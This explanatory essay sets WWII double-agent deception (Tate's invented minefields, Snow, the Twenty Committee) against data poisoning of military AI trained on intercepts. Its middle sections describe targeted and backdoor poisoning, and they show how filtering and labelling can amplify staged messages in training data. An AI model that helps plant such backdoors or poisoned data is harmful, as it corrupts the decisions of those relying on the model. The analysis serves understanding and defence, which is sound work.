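# Feeding deception through channels the enemy is known to monitor, from Double Cross to data poisoning

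## Deceiving a listener who is known to be listening

Armies and intelligence services have long deceived their enemies through channels that those enemies secretly read. A government that finds a tapped telephone line, a broken cipher or a foreign spy on its soil can close the leak, or leave it open and choose what the enemy receives through it. Here, the collector is the side that intercepts the messages or receives the spy's reports, and the deceiver is the side that stages some of them. A monitored channel is any radio net, telephone line, agent or other source that the deceiver knows the collector is reading. During the Second World War, Britain, its allies and the Soviet Union all deceived Germany this way, using double agents, invented armies and staged radio traffic.

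Besides handing an intercepted message to an officer, a collector can now use it, along with many thousands of others, to train a machine-learning model, a program that derives its own rules from examples. Whether the wartime methods would work on such a listener is a separate question from whether they worked on the Germans, and answering it requires some background on both the methods and machine learning.

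### Tate and the minefields

In September 1940 a German spy parachuted into England, where the British were expecting him. They had caught his friend, who landed a little earlier, within hours, and the friend had talked, partly because they promised to spare the second man's life. The second spy broke down under interrogation, agreed to work for the British and became the agent Tate. By mid-October he was exchanging radio messages with his German employers in Hamburg, and he continued until less than a day before the city fell in May 1945. MI5, the British security service, ran him, as it ran Snow and its other controlled agents (spies who send reports written or approved by the side they are supposed to be spying on). According to *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), the Germans considered Tate a "pearl" among agents and naturalised him by wireless so that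 he could receive the Iron Cross. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don who chaired the committee that approved the agents' messages, wrote the book in 1945 as a secret report.

According to Masterman, German submarines could again lie in wait close to the British coast towards the end of 1944, because they had begun to carry the Schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them recharge their batteries under water. Deep minefields would have caught them while surface ships passed safely overhead, but the British navy had too few mines and too few ships to lay them. So Tate resumed reporting on a friend who served in the minelayer HMS *Plover* and talked freely in Tate's London flat. The friend was notional, meaning that he existed only in reports to the enemy. Through him Tate described one minefield after another that nobody had laid. The British also let Tate report real submarine losses, which other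 weapons had caused, before the Germans knew the details. When the Red Cross later listed survivors as prisoners, the friend's reputation rose. Then a U-boat signalled, without giving its exact position, that mine damage had forced it to scuttle itself. The Germans took this as proof of Tate's reports and closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines.

*Spoofing the Subs* (2018), a short history note from the US National Security Agency, gives a different version, based largely on the memoir of Ewen Montagu, a leading figure in the deception work. In this version, the request comes just after the Normandy landings of June 1944, and the purpose is to keep U-boats away from a landmark off southern Ireland that they used to fix their position. Tate's first message gets no reaction. A submarine then sinks nearby without sending any signal, and Tate's controllers exploit the loss by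 sending a furious second message, in which he refuses to risk his life for people who ignore him. His handler soothes him, and a few days later the British decrypt an order barring U-boats from the area.

The two accounts contradict each other on the date and the lost submarine. Masterman wrote within months of the war's end with access to the files, which favours his date. Both accounts agree on the invented mines, on the size of the closed area, and that a piece of luck came before the German order. Masterman thought nobody could work out exactly how much the deception was worth.

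The case has all the parts that this kind of deception needs. The first is a channel that the collector trusted, because of four years of traffic rather than anything in the minefield messages. The second is a false story that the collector could hardly check, since aerial photographs do not show deep mines and the British already controlled the German spies in Britain who might have asked around. The third is a decision for the story to change, in this case where U-boats could go. A German officer's belief in the mines was of no use to the British until somebody issued an order. A 2019 US Army manual makes the same point about deception in general, which, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises it, tries to make an opponent act against his own interests or hold back when acting would help him. The fourth is a way to see the result, which the decrypted German signals provided.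 In the NSA's version, the controllers needed these signals because they had to know that the first message had failed before they could write the second.

### Secrecy, propaganda and planted papers

Plain secrecy tries to deny the enemy all information. Masterman calls this the primary object of a security service but argues that no service can fully achieve it. He counts six sources from which Germany could learn about wartime Britain: air reconnaissance, intercepted wireless, prisoners, knowledge from before 1940 checked against the current press, neutral embassies and agents. MI5 claimed to control only the agents. But unlike secrecy, control of even one source lets the deceiver know what the enemy receives through it, select it, and eventually falsify it. A spy who sends nothing useful loses his employers' attention, so to keep the channel alive the deceiver has to give away real facts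 that a service devoted to secrecy would withhold.

A propagandist needs his message to reach and move many people, and he may not mind if they know where it came from. Tate's reports went to a few officers, who valued them because they thought the British knew nothing of the correspondence. The distinction is not always clear. In 1943 another controlled agent, Bronx, answered German questions about gas warfare with a glowing account of British preparations, implying that gas would help Britain more than Germany. Masterman describes this as an insidious form of propaganda, though Bronx delivered it as a private report to the Germans who had asked for it.

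Other deceptions use channels that the enemy may not be reading. In Operation Mincemeat, in 1943, the British put a corpse in the sea off Spain, dressed as a military courier and carrying false plans for an invasion of Greece and Crete. The planners were confident that the Spanish would show the papers to the Germans, and they were right, but they could not be sure beforehand. They had never used the channel before and could use it only once. Tate's controllers, by contrast, knew that Hamburg was reading his messages because it replied to them.

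The same distinction applies to people who try to corrupt AI models from outside. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) notes that an attacker may only have to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, such as on a public website. That resembles the corpse off Spain. An army that knows an enemy is recording a particular radio net is closer to the position of Tate's controllers, because it can expect its transmissions to be collected, but it may have no idea what happens to the recordings afterwards.

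### Making the enemy certain, or making him unsure

Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who wrote *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980) with colleagues for the CIA, named two types of deception by their intended effect on the enemy. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, misleading or M-type deception reduces the enemy's doubt and leaves him "very certain and very wrong". Ambiguity-increasing or A-type deception shows him several plausible courses of action so that he delays or hesitates.

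In a hypothetical example, a defender has twelve divisions to guard three beaches and divides them in proportion to how likely he thinks a landing is at each. Honest evidence leads him to assign a probability of 0.5 to beach A, where the landing will come, 0.3 to beach B and 0.2 to beach C, so he puts six divisions at A.

| What the defender believes | A | B | C | Divisions at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
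| Honest evidence | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6 |
| After A-type deception | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 |
| After M-type deception towards B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 1 |
| M-type deception, seen through | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 8 or 9 |

M-type deception gains much more when it works. It also makes the defender feel better informed, as his uncertainty falls from about 1.5 bits to 0.6. The last row shows the risk. If he realises that he has been lied to about B, he can rule it out, and he then guards A more heavily than if nobody had tried to deceive him. A-type deception gains less but also risks less, because an enemy who sees through one of several false alternatives still has to worry about the others. Its success is harder to observe, since a commander who hesitates may be deceived or may just be slow. Tate's minefields were M-type, and the order closing a stretch of sea was unmistakable evidence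 that the deception had worked.

### How a model learns, and three ways to corrupt it

Suppose a collector has ten thousand intercepted messages and knows, for each, whether the unit that sent it attacked within two days. Each message paired with its answer is a training example, and the answer ("attack" or "routine") is the label. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in a simple model to billions in a large one.

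Training from scratch starts with random parameters. The training program puts a message through the formula and gets a guess, say a probability of 0.3 that an attack is coming. A second formula, the loss, scores how far the guess lies from the label. The program then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would have made the loss smaller, and moves each one slightly that way:

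θ(new) = θ(old) − η · g

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, g (the gradient) for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small number that sets the length of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times and on small groups of messages at once. What it is looking for is the θ that makes the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

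minimise (1/n) · [L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ)]

When training ends, the collector can apply the formula to new messages without consulting the old ones. A language model learns in the same way, except that its task is to predict the next word of a text, so the next word serves as the label. A collector with few intercepts may prefer fine-tuning, which means taking a model that somebody else has trained on a great deal of material and training it further on them.

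Training a model assumes that the examples resemble the data the model will later be used on. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption by placing material in the training data to make the model behave as he wishes or perform worse than it should. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, distinguishes three kinds of poisoning.

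Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's error on everything. In the example, the attack forecasts would become unreliable for every unit on every day.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on chosen cases and leaves its other answers unchanged. The model would still forecast well in general, but it would label one brigade's messages before one particular attack as routine.

In backdoor poisoning, the poisoner adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the wrong label he wants the model to give. If training messages containing the phrase always carry the label "routine", the model learns to link the two. The poisoner can later put the phrase in any message to get that label. Targeted poisoning requires him to choose his cases before training, whereas a backdoor lets him choose them afterwards.

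These definitions come from research mostly on image classifiers, where the poisoner is often assumed to choose the labels. A deceiver on a radio net writes the messages, but the collector's analysts or events determine the labels, and he can influence those only through what he lets the analysts see. If the collector is training a language model, this obstacle largely disappears, because the deceiver's own words serve as the labels.

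The three kinds also differ in how easily the collector notices them. He can test his model on messages whose outcome he already knows, and indiscriminate poisoning bad enough to matter should show up as a poor score, after which he may stop using the model or look for the cause. The other two need not affect the score. The later survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that large neural networks can memorise poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on clean ones, so the bad behaviour may not appear until the right input arrives. This corresponds roughly to Daniel and Herbig's distinction, since a collector who relies on a backdoored model is confidently wrong, while one who has found his model to be unreliable is merely unsure. But a model degraded across the board can go on giving definite answers, and if nobody tests it, its user is wrong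 in many directions without any doubt.

The earliest widely known case was crude. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn language from the people who talked to it, and it learned to produce offensive statements. Its users needed only to know that it was learning from their messages, not to have access to Microsoft's computers.

### One report at a time, or all of them together

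An intelligence officer can check which agent sent a report. If an agent has sent three hundred reports and a captured document proves the latest one false, the officer can reread the other 299 and discard whatever depended on them. Masterman's committee planned on the assumption that the Germans did something like this. It expected them to distrust two agents who contradicted each other on an important fact, and probably to drop one whom a better source contradicted. In practice, German officers were often poor judges of their own agents, because the officers' prestige and probably their income depended on those agents, but another officer could still have checked the files.

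Training keeps no such file. Each report moves the parameters a little, and after T steps they stand at

θ(T) = θ(0) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Subtracting the steps that came from the bad agent would not undo its influence. The program calculated each g from the parameters as the earlier steps had left them, so taking out an early report would have altered every later step. The clean remedy is to train again without the suspect reports, which requires the collector to still know which they are. Techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a finished model are usually called unlearning, but as of April 2026 Hershkovitz still judged them immature and costly.

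A deceiver may therefore be able to skip the years of truthful reporting that made the Germans trust Tate, since the plain training procedure gives a new source's message the same weight in the average as an established source's. But he can no longer count on a few messages being decisive. Tate closed 3,600 square miles with a short series of reports that somebody in Germany read and took seriously. The same reports among a million training examples would make up a tiny fraction of the average, and might change nothing unless they were of a kind the model learns easily.

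A collector can also multiply each example's training loss by a weight, lower for sources it doubts and zero for those it rejects. Zhao and colleagues point out that builders of very large models find it impractical to check every example. Material scraped from the web also often comes with little record of its origin. An interception service, by contrast, normally knows which net it took a message from and on what day, and can keep that record with the message. Someone would still have to suspect a source before lowering its weight.

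## How intercepted communications become training data

A record of where each message came from is useful only to a collector that trains models on intercepts. Governments rarely discuss this practice, and the best public evidence concerns an Israeli unit that has done it and an American department that plans something similar.

### Unit 8200's language model

In March 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the surveillance and cyber unit of Israeli military intelligence, was training a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, on conversations it had intercepted from Palestinians. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the findings mentioned phone calls and texts in Palestinian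 Arabic and Lebanese dialects.

Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, had already told a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv that the army set up a team after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The team hoped that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict "who the next terrorist will be". It made little progress at first. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refused to let the unit build its model into an internal, offline system, and the models then available could process the formal Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects. The unit therefore set out to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever held. After October 2023, engineers from technology companies joined the unit as reservists because of the war in Gaza, and they knew how to train a model on that data.

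One source put the training material at 100 billion words, and Sayedoff spoke of "psychotic amounts", but neither gave a breakdown. The magazine wrote that the words came only "in part" from surveillance and referred to millions of conversations. Ten million conversations of a thousand words each, or about seven minutes of talk, would supply a tenth of the total, so the unit either used far more conversations or got much of the text elsewhere.

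The unit wanted ordinary talk as well as suspicious talk. One source gave the example of a caller telling someone to come outside because he is waiting by the school. An intelligence officer would ignore the call, but "for a model like this, it's gold", because very little spoken Arabic is written down on the internet. A deceiver's message therefore need not look important to end up in the training data. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit was taking highly personal information from people not suspected of a crime to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion.

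The sources expected the model to answer questions about particular people by analyzing large quantities of surveillance material. The army already had smaller models that transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew and sorted them. It used one of these to find people whose words indicated "troublemaking", and it had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Unit 8200 was still training the large model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had deployed it. The army declined to answer specific questions and said only that professionals led a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

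In 2026 the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh published a study by Sarah Fathallah of automated voice surveillance. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *Colonising Voices*, she found that most of the available information about the Israeli system comes from journalists, former officials and human-rights groups rather than official documents. The evidence for the model is therefore a few anonymous sources, one officer's lecture and a reply in which the army did not deny it. This establishes that the project existed, but not how well the model works.

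### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified systems could process such data but not be trained on it. The military was already using them that way, for example to analyse targets in Iran.

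When a model reads a document, the software places the text next to the user's question and runs the formula on both together:

answer = f(question + document; θ)

When a model reads a document only in a prompt, its parameters θ don't change, so the document doesn't affect its answer to the next user, whose prompt doesn't include it. Training changes θ, so the document can affect any later answer, including answers to people who have no right to see it. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this as a risk of the Defense Department's plan, as reported in Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. If the whole department shared one model, staff could obtain information above their clearance.

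Under the plan, training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The official said that the Pentagon would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder gives surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples of what the models might eventually learn from. Analysts draw on intercepts to write both, so a staged message could reach the model in the words of an analyst who believed it.

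Since then the Pentagon has put more models on classified networks, which is different from training them there. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to "deploy" their AI on those networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The announcement promised to "streamline data synthesis" (Breaking Defense, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off the models of Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on how the military could use them. His reported remarks concerned which companies' models the military uses, not what the models learn from.

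The contracts do not settle the matter either. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the deals the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of data, but this does not necessarily give the companies a right to train on it. In Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*, lawyers advise that defence contracts should state explicitly whether a company may use government data to train or fine-tune its model. In July 2026 Mark Ginsberg, a technology and security analyst, still described classified training as something the Pentagon was exploring, so it appears to remain a plan.

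### From a radio net to a model

The Israeli and American accounts both omit some stages between an intercept and a trained model, but any collector has to do roughly the same things. Suppose that a brigade headquarters is preparing to attack and knows that the enemy is listening. It sends a request for stoves and winter clothing to suggest that it will stay where it is until spring.

**Collection.** The enemy's receiver records the sound of the transmission, and usually its time, frequency and direction. The collector has more evidence about the message at this stage than at any later one. An experienced intercept operator might notice that the transmitter is in the wrong place, that the voice is new, or that a headquarters that normally encrypts its supply requests has sent this one in clear. Software can help recognize the voice. Fathallah describes voiceprints, which identify a speaker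 by features such as pitch and rhythm even if he changes his words or his telephone. But if a machine stores thousands of hours of recordings and nobody listens to them, the evidence is kept but not examined.

**Transcription and translation.** The collector turns the sound into text. A human linguist may hear that the speaker is reading from a script, or that his accent does not match the unit he claims to belong to, and can note it. A transcription program normally produces just the words. Translation then removes the dialect as well. +972 Magazine reported that commanders in the West Bank can read raw intelligence in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. This saves time but removes the person most likely to notice that a conversation sounds wrong. A collector that trains a model directly on recordings would keep the voice but have to handle far more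 data.

Most intercepts are of little use for training a model to forecast attacks, so the collector selects messages about troops and supplies. Suppose it holds ten million intercepts, 200 of them staged by the enemy. If it keeps one in a thousand of the ordinary messages, about 10,000 remain. Staged messages are about military matters by design, so suppose half of them pass the filter, leaving 100. Selection has then raised the staged share from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 100.

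| | Ordinary messages | Staged messages | Staged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything intercepted | 9,999,800 | 200 | 0.002% |
| After selection | 10,000 | 100 | about 1% |

The filter, which the collector added to improve the data, has raised the deceiver's share of it about five hundredfold. An analyst choosing messages by hand could notice that several units had asked for stoves in the same week, while a keyword search would just return all the requests. The search also removes the surrounding traffic, such as the routine chatter a real headquarters would have produced around the request.

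A large language model can further reduce the analyst's role. Just Security points out that earlier intelligence software needed people to sort information into categories before analysis, whereas language models can take in transcripts and reports as they are. Unit 8200's model needed even less selection because its builders wanted everyday conversation. Staged messages would be a tiny share of such a dataset, but nobody would have had a reason to read them.

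**Labelling.** For a forecasting model, somebody has to attach the answer "attack" or "routine" to the request for stoves. Suppose an analyst does it on the day and thinks there is a 30% chance that the brigade is about to attack. If the form allows only two answers, he enters "routine", and his doubt disappears. The effect on the model is easy to calculate. A common loss for questions with two answers is

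L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability of an attack and y is the label, 1 for "attack" and 0 for "routine". With y = 0, the loss falls all the way as p approaches zero, so training pushes the model towards certainty that no attack is coming. If the collector had recorded the analyst's doubt as y = 0.3, the loss would be lowest at p = 0.3, and the model would learn to be as unsure as he was.

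The collector can instead wait and label each message by what happens next. When the brigade attacks two days later, its request for stoves is labelled "attack", and the model learns, if anything, that requests for stoves are a warning. The deception may have fooled the officers on the day, but it makes the next one harder. This correction works only if later events show that the message was false. They would not have done so for Tate's minefields, because the order that closed the area also kept out the submarines that might have found it safe.

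Training a language model doesn't require such a label, so nobody has to judge the message before adding it to the training data. The request for stoves then becomes an example of how headquarters ask for things.

The last chance to notice a planted message comes when engineers prepare the data and test the model. When they train a model from scratch, the collection is usually too large to read, so they mostly look at totals and test scores. A fine-tuning set may have only thousands of examples, so people can read a sample, but each planted message also makes up a larger share of the data. Test scores can be misleading because the collector may take the test questions from the same intercepts. Some of the correct answers will then be the deceiver's, and a model that repeats his story will score higher.

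The training text no longer shows the sender, date or reliability of the source unless the collector has written them into it. A sender's writing habits are harder to remove than his name. Just Security cites studies in which language models matched anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles using what the account holders had written. If one officer writes the messages for several units, a model might detect the resemblance, though someone would have to ask it the right question.

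### Learning from a staged message and looking it up

The collector may put the transcripts in a database instead of training a model on them. When an officer asks whether the brigade is about to move, the software searches the database and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from it. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* presents it as a way for agencies to use AI without storing secrets in the model and to limit each analyst to the material the job requires.

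The request for stoves could mislead this system too, but it has not poisoned the model's training. The system goes wrong only when its search returns the staged message, and it can show the officer the transcript along with the date, the net and any doubts a linguist wrote down. A collector that discovers the trick can delete the message and ask again. If the wrong answer persists and nothing else in the database supports it, the cause is probably in the model's parameters, which deleting the message does not change.

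A single convincing message can decide a retrieval system's answer, because a search may return only three passages, whereas a training run averages over millions of examples. In this respect the system is more like the German officers who read Tate's reports than like a trained model. Its answers can also become training data, since an officer may save one as an intelligence report and the collector may later train a model on its reports.

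The published accounts of Unit 8200's model don't make clear which of these it does. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said the main benefit of such models to intelligence agencies was retrieving data scattered across many sources. A model could learn to understand spoken Arabic from 100 billion words and still look up the facts about a particular person. Staged calls would then have little effect on its grasp of the language but could greatly change its answers about that person.

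### Known cases and warnings

Ginsberg wrote in *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (Breaking Defense) that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had already encountered poisoned models in its own systems. The real cases he describes come from the open web. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab audited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It found material from the Russian outlet RT, an influence operation close to the Chinese government, and the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. When prompted, a major model that anyone can download repeated some of this content almost word for word.

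None of that came through an intercepted channel, and the cases he lists include no publicly documented poisoning through intercepts. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a deceiver who announced his success would lose the channel, and a collector that had been fooled would be reluctant to admit it. Masterman's secret report on the double agents did not reach the public for 27 years.

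Staged messages may also have entered a model by accident. Hamas reportedly staged telephone calls for Israeli listeners before October 2023. If those calls are in Israel's Arabic archive and nobody removed them, Unit 8200's model may have learned from them. This would be contamination more than an attack, since Hamas would have been trying to fool intelligence officers.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* expects armies to attack the data that military AI trains on and analyses, and warns that the damage could spread beyond the targeting system that an attacker meant to fool. It gives the example of a Chinese merchant ship that the US military almost boarded after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone planted the error,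 but it shows that a wrong conclusion from a system that combines secret and public sources can come close to causing a military confrontation.

Current and former officials have mostly talked about dangers other than planted falsehoods. Michael complained that the Pentagon had relied on a single company's model. Mehta worried about secrets leaking out of a model. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told +972 Magazine and its partners that such tools risk "drawing false connections", which could happen even with honest data. Ginsberg wrote that most of the defence professionals he speaks to do not know that training data can be poisoned. That is one analyst's impression, but a collector that has never considered the possibility is unlikely to keep the records it would need to find a staged message later.

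## Controlling the enemy's sources: the Double Cross agents

An analyst who doubts a message can compare it with reports from other sources. During the Second World War, MI5 weakened that check by taking over nearly all the German spies in Britain, starting with an unreliable engineer and his radio.

### Snow's transmitter

In *MI5 in World War II*, Christopher Andrew traces the system back to Christopher Draper, a First World War pilot who worked as a double agent in the mid-1930s. Draper did little to deceive the Germans, but he showed MI5 how German intelligence kept in touch with its agents in Britain, which led MI5 to Snow.

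Snow was a Welsh-born electrical engineer whose employer held Admiralty contracts. He travelled to Germany on business and reported what he learned, first to the Admiralty and then, briefly in 1936, to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Late that year the British intercepted a letter from him to a Hamburg postbox they knew the Abwehr, German military intelligence, was using. He confessed in December and claimed he had joined the Germans only to penetrate their service. Masterman was never sure how much of this to believe. Prosecuting a man who had worked for MI6 would have been awkward, so the authorities left him alone and went on intercepting most of his letters.

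In January 1939 the Germans sent Snow a ticket for the cloakroom at Victoria Station, where they had left a transmitter in a suitcase. He showed the transmitter to the police, who had it examined and gave it back, but he could not reach Hamburg with it. When war broke out the police arrested him, and he told them where he had hidden the set. They installed it in his cell in Wandsworth Prison. After some difficulty he got through to Hamburg, asked for a meeting in Holland and told his handler to bring the code for weather reports. Masterman dates the start of the Double Cross system to that message.

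Snow met his handler, Major Ritter, several times in Holland and Belgium over the following months, and the meetings exposed part of the German organisation. Ritter gave him instructions in the form of photographs the size of a postage stamp and put him in touch with Charlie, a photographer who could develop them. Charlie had worked for the Germans only because they threatened his brother, and he proved loyal to Britain. Two letters containing Snow's pay led the British to a woman near Bournemouth, whom they imprisoned. Snow also took along a retired police inspector who posed as a Welsh nationalist, and the Germans discussed sending him arms and explosives by submarine.

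The Germans had given Snow a code as well. The radio operator in charge of his case could recognise Hamburg's station by its sound and its operators' habits, so he also listened to its other traffic and found it exchanging messages with a ship off the Norwegian coast. Several Abwehr codes were based on the opening and five-letter form of Snow's code. Knowing his code helped the British to break others, and they later learned from the decrypts whether Berlin believed the agents.

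Snow himself remained a risk because MI5 could control everything he sent by radio but not what he might say to Ritter in person. In May 1940 Ritter arranged to meet Snow on a trawler in the North Sea, and MI5 sent Biscuit, a former thief and confidence trickster, to pose as Snow's new recruit. Snow apparently thought Biscuit was a real German agent and talked like one to reassure him, which convinced Biscuit that Snow was about to betray him. When an aircraft gave the agreed signal two days early, Biscuit ordered the crew to put out the lights and sail home, with Snow under guard. Ritter later accepted the excuse that they had missed each other in fog.

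### Why the Abwehr's new agents fell into British hands

Until the spring of 1940 people still travelled fairly freely between Britain and the Continent. Early that year, for example, a German who later worked for MI5 came over to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage. After France fell in June, lawful travellers could enter only through Sweden or Portugal, and MI5 could examine them without great difficulty. The Abwehr's Hamburg station could also no longer meet its agents in the neutral countries that Germany had occupied. Masterman thought a serious German effort to send spies before these conquests might have stretched MI5 to its limits. He claims control of German espionage in Britain only until British armies returned to France in 1944, when so many people began crossing the Channel again that nobody could be sure of them all.

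The Abwehr landed more than 25 agents in Britain between September and November 1940, mostly by parachute or small boat. They usually had a radio and about £200, enough to live on for the month or two before the expected invasion. Almost none could have contacted Hamburg by radio without help from British technicians, because they lacked the training or their sets were defective. They also carried poor identity papers, which the Abwehr had prepared from information sent by Snow. An agent named Jacobs, who parachuted in in January 1941, had a card in the name of James Rymer, and Snow had supplied both the name and the details of the card by radio. The British could therefore recognise papers based on information they had sent through Snow.

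To use a captured spy as a double agent, the British had to find him before he reported home, and he had to agree to change sides. Hardly anyone could know about his capture, since a newspaper story or village gossip might reach Germany. MI5 also had to understand his code well enough to satisfy Hamburg. Most of the parachutists failed on one of these points. Too many people knew about Jacobs, for example, and the British executed him. MI5 generally opposed executions, because a live spy could still answer questions, but Masterman accepted that some had to die. If all their agents had survived, the Germans might have wondered why.

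The Germans helped by putting new agents in touch with old ones. When Summer, the friend who had talked about Tate, reported that he was hurt and sleeping in the open, Hamburg ordered Snow to help him. In the story the Germans received, Biscuit met Summer at a railway station, took him to London and nursed him through an illness. In reality Summer was in British custody and had tried to kill himself. In January 1941 he half strangled a guard and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe tied to it, apparently hoping to cross the sea. The motorcycle broke down. Snow explained Summer's silence by telling Hamburg that Summer had fled the police.

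At least one spy seems to have avoided capture. Ter Braak found lodgings in Cambridge in November 1940, apparently never managed to contact Germany, and killed himself, probably when his money ran out. His identity card contained five gross errors.

MI5 had much less success offering the Germans its own agents. It sent promising Englishmen to neutral countries in the hope that the Abwehr would recruit them, but the Abwehr rarely did and seemed to trust only agents it had discovered itself. So the British controlled the system mostly by taking over channels the Germans had already opened.

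### The case officer's work

After Summer's escape, MI5 made one officer personally responsible for each agent. B1a, the section that ran the agents, had about five of these case officers. They paid, housed and guarded the agents, prepared their messages, and tried to imagine what a real spy in that position would do. If an agent had told Hamburg three weeks earlier that he was down to £20, his case officer would remember that it was time for the agent to demand money.

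When Hamburg asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or someone sent by B1a visited the town and looked around as cautiously as a spy would. The British had learned the value of such visits by interrogating German agents who claimed to be refugees. A man who had invented his journey might describe taking a ferry across a river where a real traveller would have known there was a bridge.

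Each radio operator taps out Morse code with his own rhythm, and the Germans sometimes recorded a spy's rhythm during training. B1a had to find out whether they had, because if so the agent had to work the key himself. According to Norman Holmes Pearson, a wartime counterespionage officer who wrote the foreword to Masterman's book, the British also had to learn to imitate an agent's rhythm so that the Germans would not notice a substitute if he died or they had to remove him. B1a usually let an agent compose his own messages too, since his choice of words was easy to recognise and hard to imitate.

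That gave him a chance to warn the Germans. He might have agreed with them on some small sign, such as an unusual way of writing the date, to show that he had been caught. B1a therefore changed the dates, the word order and some of the wording before sending his first messages. Investigating his whole life first would have been safer, but Hamburg would distrust a spy who took weeks to report. With a radio agent, B1a could send one message and then pretend that the set had failed, which gave the interrogators more time.

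The Germans sometimes asked questions that only the agent could answer. They asked one man how to divide his dead grandmother's estate, and without his cooperation B1a would not have known which relatives deserved what. His answers probably made the Germans trust him more. B1a kept records of everything, and its files on Snow ran to 35 volumes. The Germans sent the agents about £85,000 during the war, which nearly paid for the Double Cross system.

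### Who approved the messages

No message could go to the Germans without written approval. MI5 could not give this itself, because that would have meant deciding, for example, whether to tell the enemy the location of an aircraft factory that bombers might attack the following week. In September 1940 the army, navy and air force directors of intelligence formed the W Board with the heads of MI6 and of the MI5 division that included B1a, and the board took on this responsibility.

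The board set up the Twenty Committee to handle the everyday work, naming it after the Roman numeral XX, which also forms a double cross. The committee met weekly from January 1941 to May 1945, 226 times in all. Its members came from the armed services, home defence, MI5, MI6 and the department that built dummy airfields. Nobody ever settled whether the committee or MI5 ran the agents, though W Board members probably thought the committee did. This seems to have done no harm, since the committee took only one vote in four and a half years.

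If the Germans asked an agent about the airfield at Northolt, he or a stand-in would find out what a spy could see from outside, and B1a would write it up. The Air Ministry might then cross out three quarters of the report, and B1a would have to make a plausible message from the rest.

The committee also compared the agents' reports to catch contradictions. It did not want them to agree too closely either, because separate spies would not normally notice the same things or describe them the same way. Two officers indexed everything each agent had sent and received, so that no agent would contradict his own reports from months earlier. B1a kept the agents apart where it could, so that the Germans would not discover several by discovering one, but the Germans sometimes told one agent to collect money from another.

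Masterman lists seven purposes for all this work:

1. to control German espionage in Britain, or as much of it as possible
2. to catch new spies
3. to learn about the German secret service's people and methods
4. to learn about its codes and ciphers
5. to work out German plans from the questions put to the agents
6. to influence those plans through the answers
7. to deceive the Germans about British plans

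Most of these aims have little to do with lying. If Germany stopped asking about beach defences, for instance, it had probably given up on invading. An agent could also influence German plans without mentioning British ones, as when one reported that airfields were badly defended in the hope that bombers would attack them instead of factories. By early 1941 the British had made some progress with the second, third and fourth aims and a little with the fifth, but large-scale deception came later.

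### How complete the control was

Masterman's central claim is that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". The early evidence came from the Germans. They used Snow's organisation to pay Summer, and they gave Tate the address of another controlled agent for emergencies. They also told Tricycle, a Yugoslav working for the British, that their best and most secret agent in Britain was Giraffe, a minor agent whom the British already controlled.

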